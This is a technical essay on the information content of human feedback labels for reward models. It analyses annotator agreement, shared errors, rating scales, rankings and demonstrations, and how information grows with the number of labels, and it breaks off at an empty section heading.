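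The highest recent agreement figure comes from a dataset that was filtered for agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for labels on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The researchers collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Such a filter can produce agreement even from random labels. Five coin tosses always include at least three identical results, so with two-way labels, keeping the best three of five would guarantee perfect agreement. On a finer scale, the filter still raises agreement, but by less. The weighting also penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so two annotators who each call a different answer "slightly better" lower the kappa only a little, although their two-way labels would contradict each other.

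Filtering may still improve the data, since the annotations it removes probably contain more mistakes than average. But a kappa computed on the filtered labels can't be used in the formula for a, which requires labels that were not selected for agreement.

### Agreement that comes from shared errors

The conversion also fails when annotators make the same mistakes. If everyone always picked the longer answer, agreement would be perfect and the formula would give 1 bit per label, but the labels would carry no information about whether the longer answer was better.

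Errors that annotators share can make the formula greatly overestimate the information in a label, even when those errors affect a small share of pairs. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, but the same flaw misleads them both on a tenth of all pairs. They then agree on 70% of the remaining pairs, which implies an independent error rate of 18% on those pairs. Adding the shared errors brings the total error rate to about 27%. At that rate a label carries 0.17 bits, less than half of the 0.36 bits that the formula gives for 73% agreement.

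Anthropic's data contain a plausible example of annotators agreeing on a mistake. The company told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts thoroughly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. If two crowdworkers trust the same broken link, their labels agree, and a third who also trusts it raises the agreement rate without correcting the error.

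Instructions can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues told annotators comparing computer code to check whether it had enough comments and followed established style. Annotators who follow these instructions will agree more, but their labels will partly record what the writers of the instructions value. That is useful to a developer who wants those values, but it is misleading if the agreement is treated as evidence of what the annotators or the public prefer.

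### Errors and real differences

So far, every disagreement has counted as a mistake by someone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of variation in labels. Some items are hard for everyone, some annotators consistently differ from others, and the same annotator may answer differently on another day because of tiredness or distraction. All three produce errors when a question has one right answer, but when the right answer depends on the person, consistent differences between annotators may be what the developer wants to measure.

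In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues looked for these causes in Anthropic's dataset. They compared its labels with the scores of eight reward models. On 7% of the pairs, no model agreed with the human label, and on another 19% only one to three did. They then sampled 160 pairs across all levels of agreement and had three people label each one again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad".

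The causes depended on the kind of disagreement. Among pairs where the new majority and all eight reward models contradicted the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to mistakes. In one such pair, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the answer marked as better suggested board games again. Where the three new annotators disagreed with each other, mistakes explained only 2% of cases. The researchers attributed 37% to different thresholds for what counts as good enough, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to highly subjective questions, such as requests for travel advice. These percentages come from small samples that the researchers coded by hand, and the reward models were themselves trained on other preference data. Still, the results suggest that much of the disagreement between annotators would remain even if they made no mistakes.

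When annotators' preferences really differ, the information a label carries depends on what the developer records. Suppose that 60% of annotators belong to one group and 40% to another, and that on a given pair everyone in the first group always chooses one answer and everyone in the second always chooses the other. If the developer draws an annotator at random without knowing their group, the label matches the majority's preference 60% of the time, so it carries 1 − h(0.4), or 0.03 bits, about that preference. If the developer knows the annotator's group, the same label carries a full bit about that group's preference.

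Two annotators drawn from this population agree 52% of the time, the same rate as two annotators from a single group with a 40% error rate. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases. Members of consistent groups would always repeat their answers, while error-prone annotators would match their own earlier answers only 52% of the time, if their errors were independent each time.

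Recording who wrote each label also helps, even if nobody knows the groups in advance. Suppose the groups disagree on each of ten pairs. Ten labels from ten anonymous annotators carry about 0.29 bits in total about the majority's preferences. Ten labels from one annotator carry about 9.03 bits, because they reduce 1,024 possible patterns to two, in which the majority either agrees with the annotator on every pair or disagrees on every pair. Real groups rarely disagree so completely, but the example shows that deleting annotator identities can remove most of a dataset's information about values.

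### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no preference to record, although both explanations assume they do. They draw on survey research about non-attitudes, the answers that people with no opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random.

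Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information. The researchers accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. A non-attitude carries no information, and because it isn't flagged as a guess, it makes the other labels less informative too. If annotators normally err 10% of the time but choose at random on a fifth of pairs, the capacity of a label falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

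The researchers measured inconsistency in two datasets of numerical scores. PRISM contains scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. A language model found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

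The 673 pairs of ratings behind the PluriHarms figure come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so the ratings should have differed somewhat. For the three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

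In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and answer. The researchers classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. Someone who scores answers erratically might also still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side.

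When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but the results section gives it as the gap between the halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

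The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and therefore won't average out as random errors would. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The flipped majorities show that the result depends on whose ratings count, but not which result is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

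They also concede that many judgements record real preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other. They are mainly concerned about value-laden or unfamiliar questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. Consistency tests cannot catch every problem, because two annotators may each be consistent while answering different questions. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, while the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

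### What a single score leaves out

A reward model that gives each answer one score may be unable to represent pooled preferences, even if every label records a real preference. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these pooled preferences as an example that no set of scores can fit. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair and loses all of the 0.08 bits that each pooled label carried about the majority's choice.

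A reward model that can't tell two answers apart never has to rank them, so it avoids some of these cycles but misses real differences. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss is the sum of the loss from cycles and the loss from missed differences. In their tests on three preference datasets, the total was often lowest for a representation with an intermediate level of detail.

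Xing measured how much of the voting pattern in Chatbot Arena is missed by giving each model a single score. The analysis excluded ties and models that were rarely compared, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 language models. Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds.

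Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them. The observed excess is unlikely to be noise (p = 0.008), though the evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

Using one score per model lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise. By the small-gap approximation, the cyclic share implies that the win rates held about 0.09 bits per vote in total, so the scores kept about 96% of that information. The votes also pool many prompts, so a model might beat a second at coding and lose to a third at poetry. This could produce a cycle between models even if a reward model that scored each answer separately would fit every vote.

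A loss of this kind can be small even when annotators have different values. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them C-B-A. On every pair, 60% of the pooled labels go to the majority's choice. The best-fitting scores predict 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C, which loses about 0.003 bits per comparison, about the same as in the Arena data. The two groups disagree about every pair, and a developer who knew each annotator's group would get a full bit from every label instead of 0.03 bits.

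## Ratings, rankings and demonstrations

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and annotator error usually reduces that to less than half a bit. Developers can also ask annotators to score each answer on a scale, say how much better one answer is, rank several answers, or write a good answer themselves. All of these formats can carry more information than a two-way choice, but errors and disagreement among annotators remove most of the gain.

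### Ratings on a scale

A rating on a scale with k points carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 2.3 for five points and 2.8 for seven. It reaches that maximum only if annotators use every point equally often. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated answers from Alpaca, a small language model, on a seven-point scale, and about 80% of the ratings were above 4. Ratings with that skew have an entropy of at most about 2.4 bits.

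By the mid-1950s, psychologists had measured how much information people can convey when they judge one thing at a time. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of several known pitches it was. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. As the number of tones rose to 14, the information listeners conveyed levelled off at about 2.5 bits, the equivalent of identifying six tones without error. Judgments of loudness conveyed 2.3 bits, saltiness 1.9, and the position of a marker on a line 3.25. People who could report the marker's position as any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much as people who could choose only from the positions in use.

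Judging several qualities at once conveys more information than judging one, but less than the sum of what each would convey if judged alone. Listeners who rated six features of a sound, each with five possible values, conveyed 7.2 of a possible 13.9 bits.

Each tone had a correct label, whereas two careful annotators can disagree about how good an answer is. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators rated 1,440 answers from Anthropic's dataset on a five-point scale, with two annotators for each answer. The two gave the same score for 36% of the answers, differed by one point for another 36%, and differed by more for the rest. The weighted kappa was 0.48.

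A simple model converts this figure into bits. It treats a rating as the answer's quality plus the annotator's error, both normally distributed. If two annotators' ratings have a correlation of ρ, quality accounts for a share ρ of the variance in each rating, and a rating carries ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits about quality. Weighted kappa is close to the correlation when annotators use the scale in the same way, so a kappa of 0.48 gives about 0.47 bits, a fifth of the ceiling. Ratings would need a correlation of about 0.97 to carry the 2.5 bits that listeners achieved with tones.

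At this level of noise, extra points on the scale add little information. For ρ = 0.5 and well-spaced categories, a five-point rating carries about 0.44 bits and a seven-point rating about 0.47, even though the maximum a rating could carry rises by about half a bit.

Part of the noise in ratings comes from annotators using the scale differently. A strict annotator may give an answer a 3 when a lenient one would give it a 4, although both see the same merits in it. This difference cancels out when one annotator compares two answers. Developers can also remove much of it by subtracting each annotator's average rating, provided they record who gave each rating and everyone rates a similar mix of answers.

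### Ratings and choices for the same answers

Developers often prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this by having the same annotators judge the same 720 pairs of answers in both formats, at different times. In the comparison task, annotators picked an answer or said they had no preference, then said how large the difference was. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was slightly lower for these graded preferences (0.43) than for ratings (0.48). When the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference for the higher-scored answer, agreement was about the same as for direct choices (0.38 and 0.40).

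The two formats often gave different results even for the same person. An annotator's ratings and choices matched on 60% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a separate outcome, but they favoured opposite answers on only 12%. The kappa between one person's ratings and choices was 0.50, not much higher than the 0.40 between two people's choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest the formats may measure different things. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because annotators didn't repeat the same task.

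Bansal and colleagues found a larger mismatch. In 500 human comparisons, the preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice 58% of the time, including cases where only one format gave a tie. If each format produced one of three equally likely outcomes at random, the two would differ 67% of the time. The researchers attribute some of the mismatch to annotators applying different standards in the two formats, such as rating dense answers highly but preferring accurate ones in a direct comparison.

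If so, the two formats carry information about somewhat different reward functions, so developers can't simply add up the bits. The format used for evaluation also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, both produced by GPT-3.5, and used each to select answers. When people compared answers side by side, the system trained on choices beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the leads were 4 points for the system trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

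*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match between formats. Annotators saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale, and then chose between them with a strength of "slightly better", "better" or "much better". After the researchers combined several annotators' labels for each pair, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of 0.55 for individual annotators who rated answers separately. Averaging explains part of this gap, and seeing both answers together probably explains some of the rest, because it made the ratings partly comparisons.

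Even so, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale cannot record a preference between two responses that both score 3.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse answer. Each model started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

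| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

With this many test items, each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between ratings and weighted preferences is within the noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotator recorded. The combination's higher score suggests that each format contains information the other lacks, although the gain is small. Adding four more ratings, including correctness and verbosity, lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.4.

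### What "slightly better" adds

The normal model gives an estimate of how much information annotators add by recording the strength of a preference. Suppose two annotators' impressions of the gap between two answers correlate at 0.5, close to the raw kappa of 0.489 in the HelpSteer2 preferences. They would then agree on 67% of two-way choices, within the range that OpenAI and Anthropic measured. A two-way label would carry 0.28 bits about the gap. Adding a tie option would raise this to about 0.37 bits, while four levels of preference would give about 0.42 and six about 0.46. An infinitely fine scale would give 0.50.

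These values are calculated for optimally spaced categories. They suggest that recording the strength of a preference can increase the information from a two-way choice by more than 50%, and that most of the gain comes from the first one or two extra categories.

Developers don't always use all the strength labels they collect. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the other two. The benefit of using strength also depends on the method. Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 91.5 overall whether they ignored strength or required a larger reward gap for stronger preferences. It scored 92.7 when they multiplied the training loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to strength.

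Liu and colleagues instead turn each label into a number between 0 and 1. A label of "slightly better" for answer A becomes 0.75, meaning that 75% of people would prefer it. They assume that the labels on a pair average to the true share of people who prefer answer A.

If that share is 80%, two-way labels must be 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also choose a tie, which counts as 0.5, they can produce the same average by choosing A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, and the variance falls to 0.06. If the scale has a point at 0.8, every label can be 0.8, and the variance is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that labels with less of this random variation leave a reward model less room to fit noise.

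They tested this with labels simulated from a larger reward model. On RewardBench, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% with two-way labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five, and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Results for a Gemma model were similar, except that going from three levels to five brought no gain. As in the calculation above, the first extra category helped most. However, the simulation ensured that labels were right on average, and real annotators who write "slightly better" may not mean that 75% of the population would prefer that response.

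### Rankings

There are K! ways to order K answers, so a ranking carries at most log₂ K! bits, which is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT and, as Dsouza and Kovatchev describe, converted each one into all the pairs it implies. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

Those 36 pairs carry fewer than 36 bits because some labels follow from others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the label for A and C adds no information. Thirty-six independent two-way labels have 2³⁶ possible patterns, about 69 billion, but only 362,880 of them correspond to a ranking. Even with a perfect annotator, the pairs carry an average of 0.51 bits each.

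The pairs taken from one ranking also share errors. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats the annotator as picking the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer with reward r is proportional to exp(r). The same probabilities result if the annotator adds one random error to each answer's reward and sorts the totals. An annotator who ranks nine answers and overlooks a mistake in answer A therefore misjudges A in all eight of its pairs. If the eight pairs were compared separately by different annotators, there would be eight chances to notice the mistake.

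*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that, in this model, comparisons with no answer in common are independent. Nine answers can form at most four such pairs at a time. The paper also shows that a developer could put several copies of the same two answers in one list and get an independent comparison from each pair of copies. It warns that this may be an artefact of the model, since a person is unlikely to judge each copy afresh.

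The remaining pairs are partly redundant, and Fisher information measures how much they add. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, picking the best of m answers supplies 1 − 1/m units of Fisher information about their rewards, so a two-way choice supplies half a unit. A ranking of K answers is a series of these choices, and together they supply as much information as 2(K − H_K) independent two-way labels, where H_K = 1 + ½ + … + 1/K. This equals 3.8 labels for four answers and 12.3 for nine. A developer who treats the 36 pairs from nine answers as independent therefore counts the evidence about three times over and makes the margins of error too small by a factor of about 1.7.

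*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting a ranking into pairs for training keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure, which a Plackett–Luce loss preserves. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the early Starling models used a loss of this kind.

With the same noise as before (ρ = 0.5), a ranking of four answers carries between 1.0 and 1.5 bits about their relative quality, and a ranking of nine carries between 3.3 and 4.0. These figures are probably too high for long lists, because they depend on annotators judging the ninth answer as carefully as the first. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings place a greater burden on annotators.

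### Demonstrations as choices from a set

In a demonstration, the annotator writes the answer that the model should have given. The usual measure of its information is surprise. If a language model gives an answer probability p, the answer conveys −log₂ p bits. If a summary is 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model gives each token a probability of one quarter on average, by geometric mean, the summary conveys 256 bits. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) sets upper limits of 128 to 384 tokens on its summaries. At the same rate, a 384-token summary would convey 768 bits.

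Most of those bits are unrelated to the writer's values. If the writer would have been equally happy with any of a billion other phrasings, the 30 bits that identify this one don't reflect a preference. Names, dates and plot details are also hard for the model to predict, but people with very different values would have included the same ones.

The part that concerns values has an exact definition in the work of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, it is everything the person could have written or done. Even switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. The probability of choosing option c is

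P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r is the person's reward function, β measures how reliably the person picks better options, and the sum runs over all the options c′. If an option isn't itself a piece of behaviour, such as a spoken instruction, a "grounding function" first translates it into behaviour that r can score.

The information a choice c carries about values is the mutual information between c and the reward function r. It equals the average of log₂(P(c | r)/P(c)), where P(c) is the probability of the choice averaged over the reward functions the developer considers possible. A phrase that everyone is equally likely to use has the same probability under every reward function, so it contributes log₂ 1, or zero.

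Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the choice can show that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not that reaching the goal is good. A demonstrated route shows both, because the person could have demonstrated a route that ended somewhere else, so fewer reward functions are consistent with the demonstration than with the comparison.

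The same applies to written answers. Suppose the developer is unsure about 20 two-way preferences, as in the twenty-questions example. A single demonstration can show the writer's position on all of them. If all 20 were relevant to the prompt and the writer followed every one, the 256-bit summary would contain 20 bits about values and 236 about wording and facts. If the writer departed from each preference 10% of the time, the 20 bits would fall to 10.6. If only five preferences were also relevant to the prompt, 2.7 bits would remain. A two-way choice between answers that differ in all 20 respects would still carry at most one bit.

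This advantage depends on knowing what the writer could have written. Jeon and colleagues warn that the developer never observes the options a demonstrator chose from, and that guessing them incorrectly can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. A writer may give a short answer because they like short answers, or because they were tired or had nothing more to say. Comparisons avoid this problem because the developer knows both options.

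In simulated environments, Jeon and colleagues had a learner request whichever kind of feedback was expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best at first, when the learner had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in summaries of book passages. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The models also learned in different ways, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning against a reward model, so these results don't measure information alone.

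### Seeing an answer and hearing only whether it was right

A similar contrast applies to training in general. A model trained on the correct answer gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it would have given that answer itself. A model trained only on whether its own attempt passed or failed gains at most h(p) bits on average. If the model has one chance in 100,000 of being right, the correct answer gives 16.6 bits and a pass/fail result gives about 0.0002 on average, because the result is almost certain to be a failure. At p = 0.5 both give one bit, and at p = 0.9 the pass/fail result gives more (0.47 bits against 0.15).

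A model may spend most of its training at pass rates so low that pass/fail results carry little information. If every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, going from one in 100,000 to one in ten takes four times as much computation as going from one in ten to near certainty.

A preference label between two answers can carry information even when the model almost never writes an answer that would pass. When both answers come from the same model, the labeller usually prefers one, however weak the model is, and it is hard to predict which.

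Some bits are also more useful than others. Internet text supplies many bits per token, but they mostly describe what such text looks like, which is only indirectly relevant to doing a task well. A pass/fail result supplies few bits, but all of them are about the outcome the developer wants. Similarly, a 256-bit demonstration isn't necessarily worth hundreds of comparisons. For learning values, the fair comparison in the example above is 0.28 bits for a choice against 3 to 11 bits for a demonstration.

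### Time per label

Annotators spend much of their time reading, so how long a label takes depends heavily on the material. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a categorical judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, and explaining it aloud took about five times as long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) measured 419 seconds for a choice between two long answers to deliberately hard questions.

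Once annotators have read the answers, they can add detail in little extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list, which raised the time to only 455 seconds. On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and ticked 3.8 reasons for each. Ticking four of the 19 reasons could carry up to 11.9 bits, so the disliked passages in a pair of answers could carry over 100 bits.

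How much of this concerns values is unknown, because annotators showed almost no agreement on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement isn't real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every flaw and annotators might endorse each other's marks if asked. A language model rewrote the passages marked as disliked, and training on the step-by-step rewrites produced a model with a human-judged Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for training on the choices alone. Some of that gain comes from the language model's existing ability to fix such flaws.

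The times in the table below are based on the work of Wu and colleagues, whose labelers spent about 2.5 minutes reading the passage, then about 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries or 4 minutes writing one. The other times are estimates that assume 0.75 minutes per summary, which is probably too little for rankings because sorting also takes time. On these figures, a ranking of nine yields about 0.4 bits per summary read, compared with 0.14 for a two-way choice, because the annotator ranking nine summaries reads each one once and compares it with eight others.

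All the yields are estimates. Those for choices, ratings and rankings assume a correlation of 0.5 between annotators and treat all disagreement as error. If the two answers to a prompt vary in quality independently, about half of the information in ratings is about how good the answers are overall, which comparisons can't show. The yield for a written summary comes from the example with 5 to 20 preferences and a 10% error rate. None of the yields accounts for labels that repeat the same information.

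| Format | Ceiling, bits | Realistic yield, bits (estimate) | Time per label, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | 1 | 0.28 | 1.5 (measured) |
| Choice with six levels of preference | 2.6 | 0.46 | 1.5 (estimate) |
| Five-point rating of one summary | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.75 (estimate) |
| Seven-point rating of one summary | 2.8 | 0.47 | 0.75 (estimate) |
| Ranking of four | 4.6 | 1.0–1.5 | 3 (estimate) |
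| Ranking of nine | 18.5 | 3.3–4.0 | 7 (estimate) |
| Written summary of 128 tokens | About 256, at 2 bits per token | 3–11 | 4 (measured) |

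## Redundancy across many labels

The yields so far are for single labels. In a dataset, labels share some information, so n labels together carry less than n times the information of one.

The chain rule of information theory expresses the total as a sum. The information that n labels carry about a reward function R is

I(R; L₁, …, Lₙ) = Σ [H(Lᵢ | L₁, …, Lᵢ₋₁) − H(Lᵢ | R)].

The first term is how unpredictable each label is to a developer who has all the earlier labels. The second is how unpredictable that label would be to someone who knew R. The formula assumes that annotators err independently. If all pairs are equally hard, the second term is h(e).

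The examples below use e = 0.161, the error rate that corresponds to 73% agreement under these assumptions. At that rate, a label that nobody could predict carries 0.36 bits. Making labels easier to predict lowers the first term but doesn't change the second.

### Several labels on one pair

The first label on a pair makes the second easier to predict, because a second annotator agrees with it 73% of the time. The second label therefore adds h(0.73) − h(0.161), or about 0.2 bits. The totals in the table are for two answers that were equally likely beforehand to be the better one.

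| Labels on the same pair | Information about which answer is better, bits | Number of labels × 0.36 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 3.64 |

Three labels carry 0.71 bits if they are all on one pair and 1.09 bits if they are on three unrelated pairs. Labeling the same pair repeatedly has other uses, such as measuring the agreement rate. A developer who stores only the majority vote of three labels on one pair keeps 0.64 bits instead of 0.71, because the record no longer shows whether the vote was unanimous or split.

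If errors depend only on which answer is better, the total information from all labels on a pair can't exceed 1 bit. Shared errors lower this limit. If the same flaw misleads every annotator on a tenth of pairs, and nobody knows which pairs, the labels on a pair can't provide more than 0.53 bits about which answer is better, however many there are.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the total information from repeated labels on a pair of answers has no fixed limit, because the labels also measure the size of the gap between the answers' scores. Suppose the share of annotators who prefer answer A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One label then carries 0.28 bits about that share, 100 labels carry about 2.7, and 10,000 carry about 6.0. Once there are many labels, doubling their number adds only about half a bit.

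### Labels the reward model can already predict

Labels on different pairs can also be redundant. If thousands of labels already show that people dislike insults, a developer can predict the label on a new pair where one answer contains an insult.

Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the label it predicts. The label then adds h(p) − h(e) bits, which is one term of the chain-rule sum. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) uses the same subtraction to measure how much information the next observation will add in experiments generally. With e = 0.161, the values are as follows.

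| Confidence in the label, p | Confidence about which answer is better | Information added, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.09 |
| 84% | 100% | 0 |

The first two columns differ because of annotator error, which limits even a perfect reward model to 84% confidence in the label.

OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT correctly predicted 72.4% of labels from annotators in their training data. If the models' confidence matched their accuracy and all pairs were equally hard, a further label would add between 0.12 and 0.21 bits on average. The higher figure applies if their confidence was 72.4% on every pair, and the lower one if they were certain which answer was better on about two thirds of pairs and gave even odds on the rest.

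The formula holds only if the reward model's confidence is accurate. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, a label that contradicts it carries far more information than h(p) − h(e).

### Many labels about few quantities

Labels quickly become predictable when the reward function depends on only a few quantities. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as accuracy, length and politeness, with the weights estimated from the labels. Every label that involves accuracy helps to estimate the same weight.

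With n labels, the margin of error on each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the margin, which is worth one bit per weight. Doubling the number is worth half a bit. The information in n labels therefore grows as

I ≈ (d/2) log₂ n + a constant.

*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (Banerjee, 2025) states this law and its conditions, and credits it to a 1990 paper by Clarke and Barron. Rissanen derived the same term of ½ log n per parameter in his work on data compression in the 1980s.

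For d = 1,000 and a million labels, the first term is about 10,000 bits. Multiplying a million labels by 0.36 bits gives 360,000 bits, or 36 times as much. A second million labels would add only about 500 bits.

The constant can be large. *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2016) gives the main term as (d/2) log(n/2πe), which subtracts about 2 bits per parameter and lowers the 10,000 bits to about 7,900. The rest of the constant depends on how informative each label is about the weights and how much the developer already knew about them.

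*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) proves a bound that holds for any number of labels, so there is no constant to estimate. The bound applies to yes/no labels whose probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under the paper's assumptions about the possible weights, n labels carry at most (d/2)(1 + ln(1 + n/4d)) nats in total. The table compares the three calculations for d = 1,000.

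| Labels, n | n × 0.36, bits | (d/2) log₂ n, bits | Bound for logistic labels, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 360 | 5,000 | 880 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 6,600 | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 36,000 | 8,300 | 3,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 360,000 | 10,000 | 4,700 |

In the first row, the logarithmic formula gives 5,000 bits for 1,000 labels, but those labels can carry at most one bit each, or 1,000 bits in total. The formula describes growth once labels greatly outnumber parameters. When there are few labels per parameter, the one-bit limit matters more. In the last row, the bound is less than 0.005 bits per label.

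These totals depend heavily on d, the number of parameters in the reward function. If d were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the bound for a million labels would rise from 4,700 bits to about 160,000. This calculation doesn't determine how many parameters human values require.

The logarithmic law can fail when Banerjee's conditions don't hold. One condition is that the data must carry some information about every parameter. Labels don't meet it when they can't separate two quantities, such as reward and attention in Xing's model. An unidentifiable combination of parameters adds nothing to the total information, however many labels there are.

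The observations must also be independent once the parameters are known. This condition fails when developers choose each comparison based on earlier labels, or when annotators' standards drift. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, prove a comparable result for data that are dependent and change over time, so the law isn't limited to independent labels.

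Information grows as the logarithm of n only if the number of parameters also stays fixed. Banerjee analyses models with infinitely many parameters, most of which have effects too weak to detect until there are enough data. If the strength of these effects falls off slowly, as a power law, the information grows as a power of n. People's preferences could be like this, with a few strong preferences that show up early and a long tail of finer ones.

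### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

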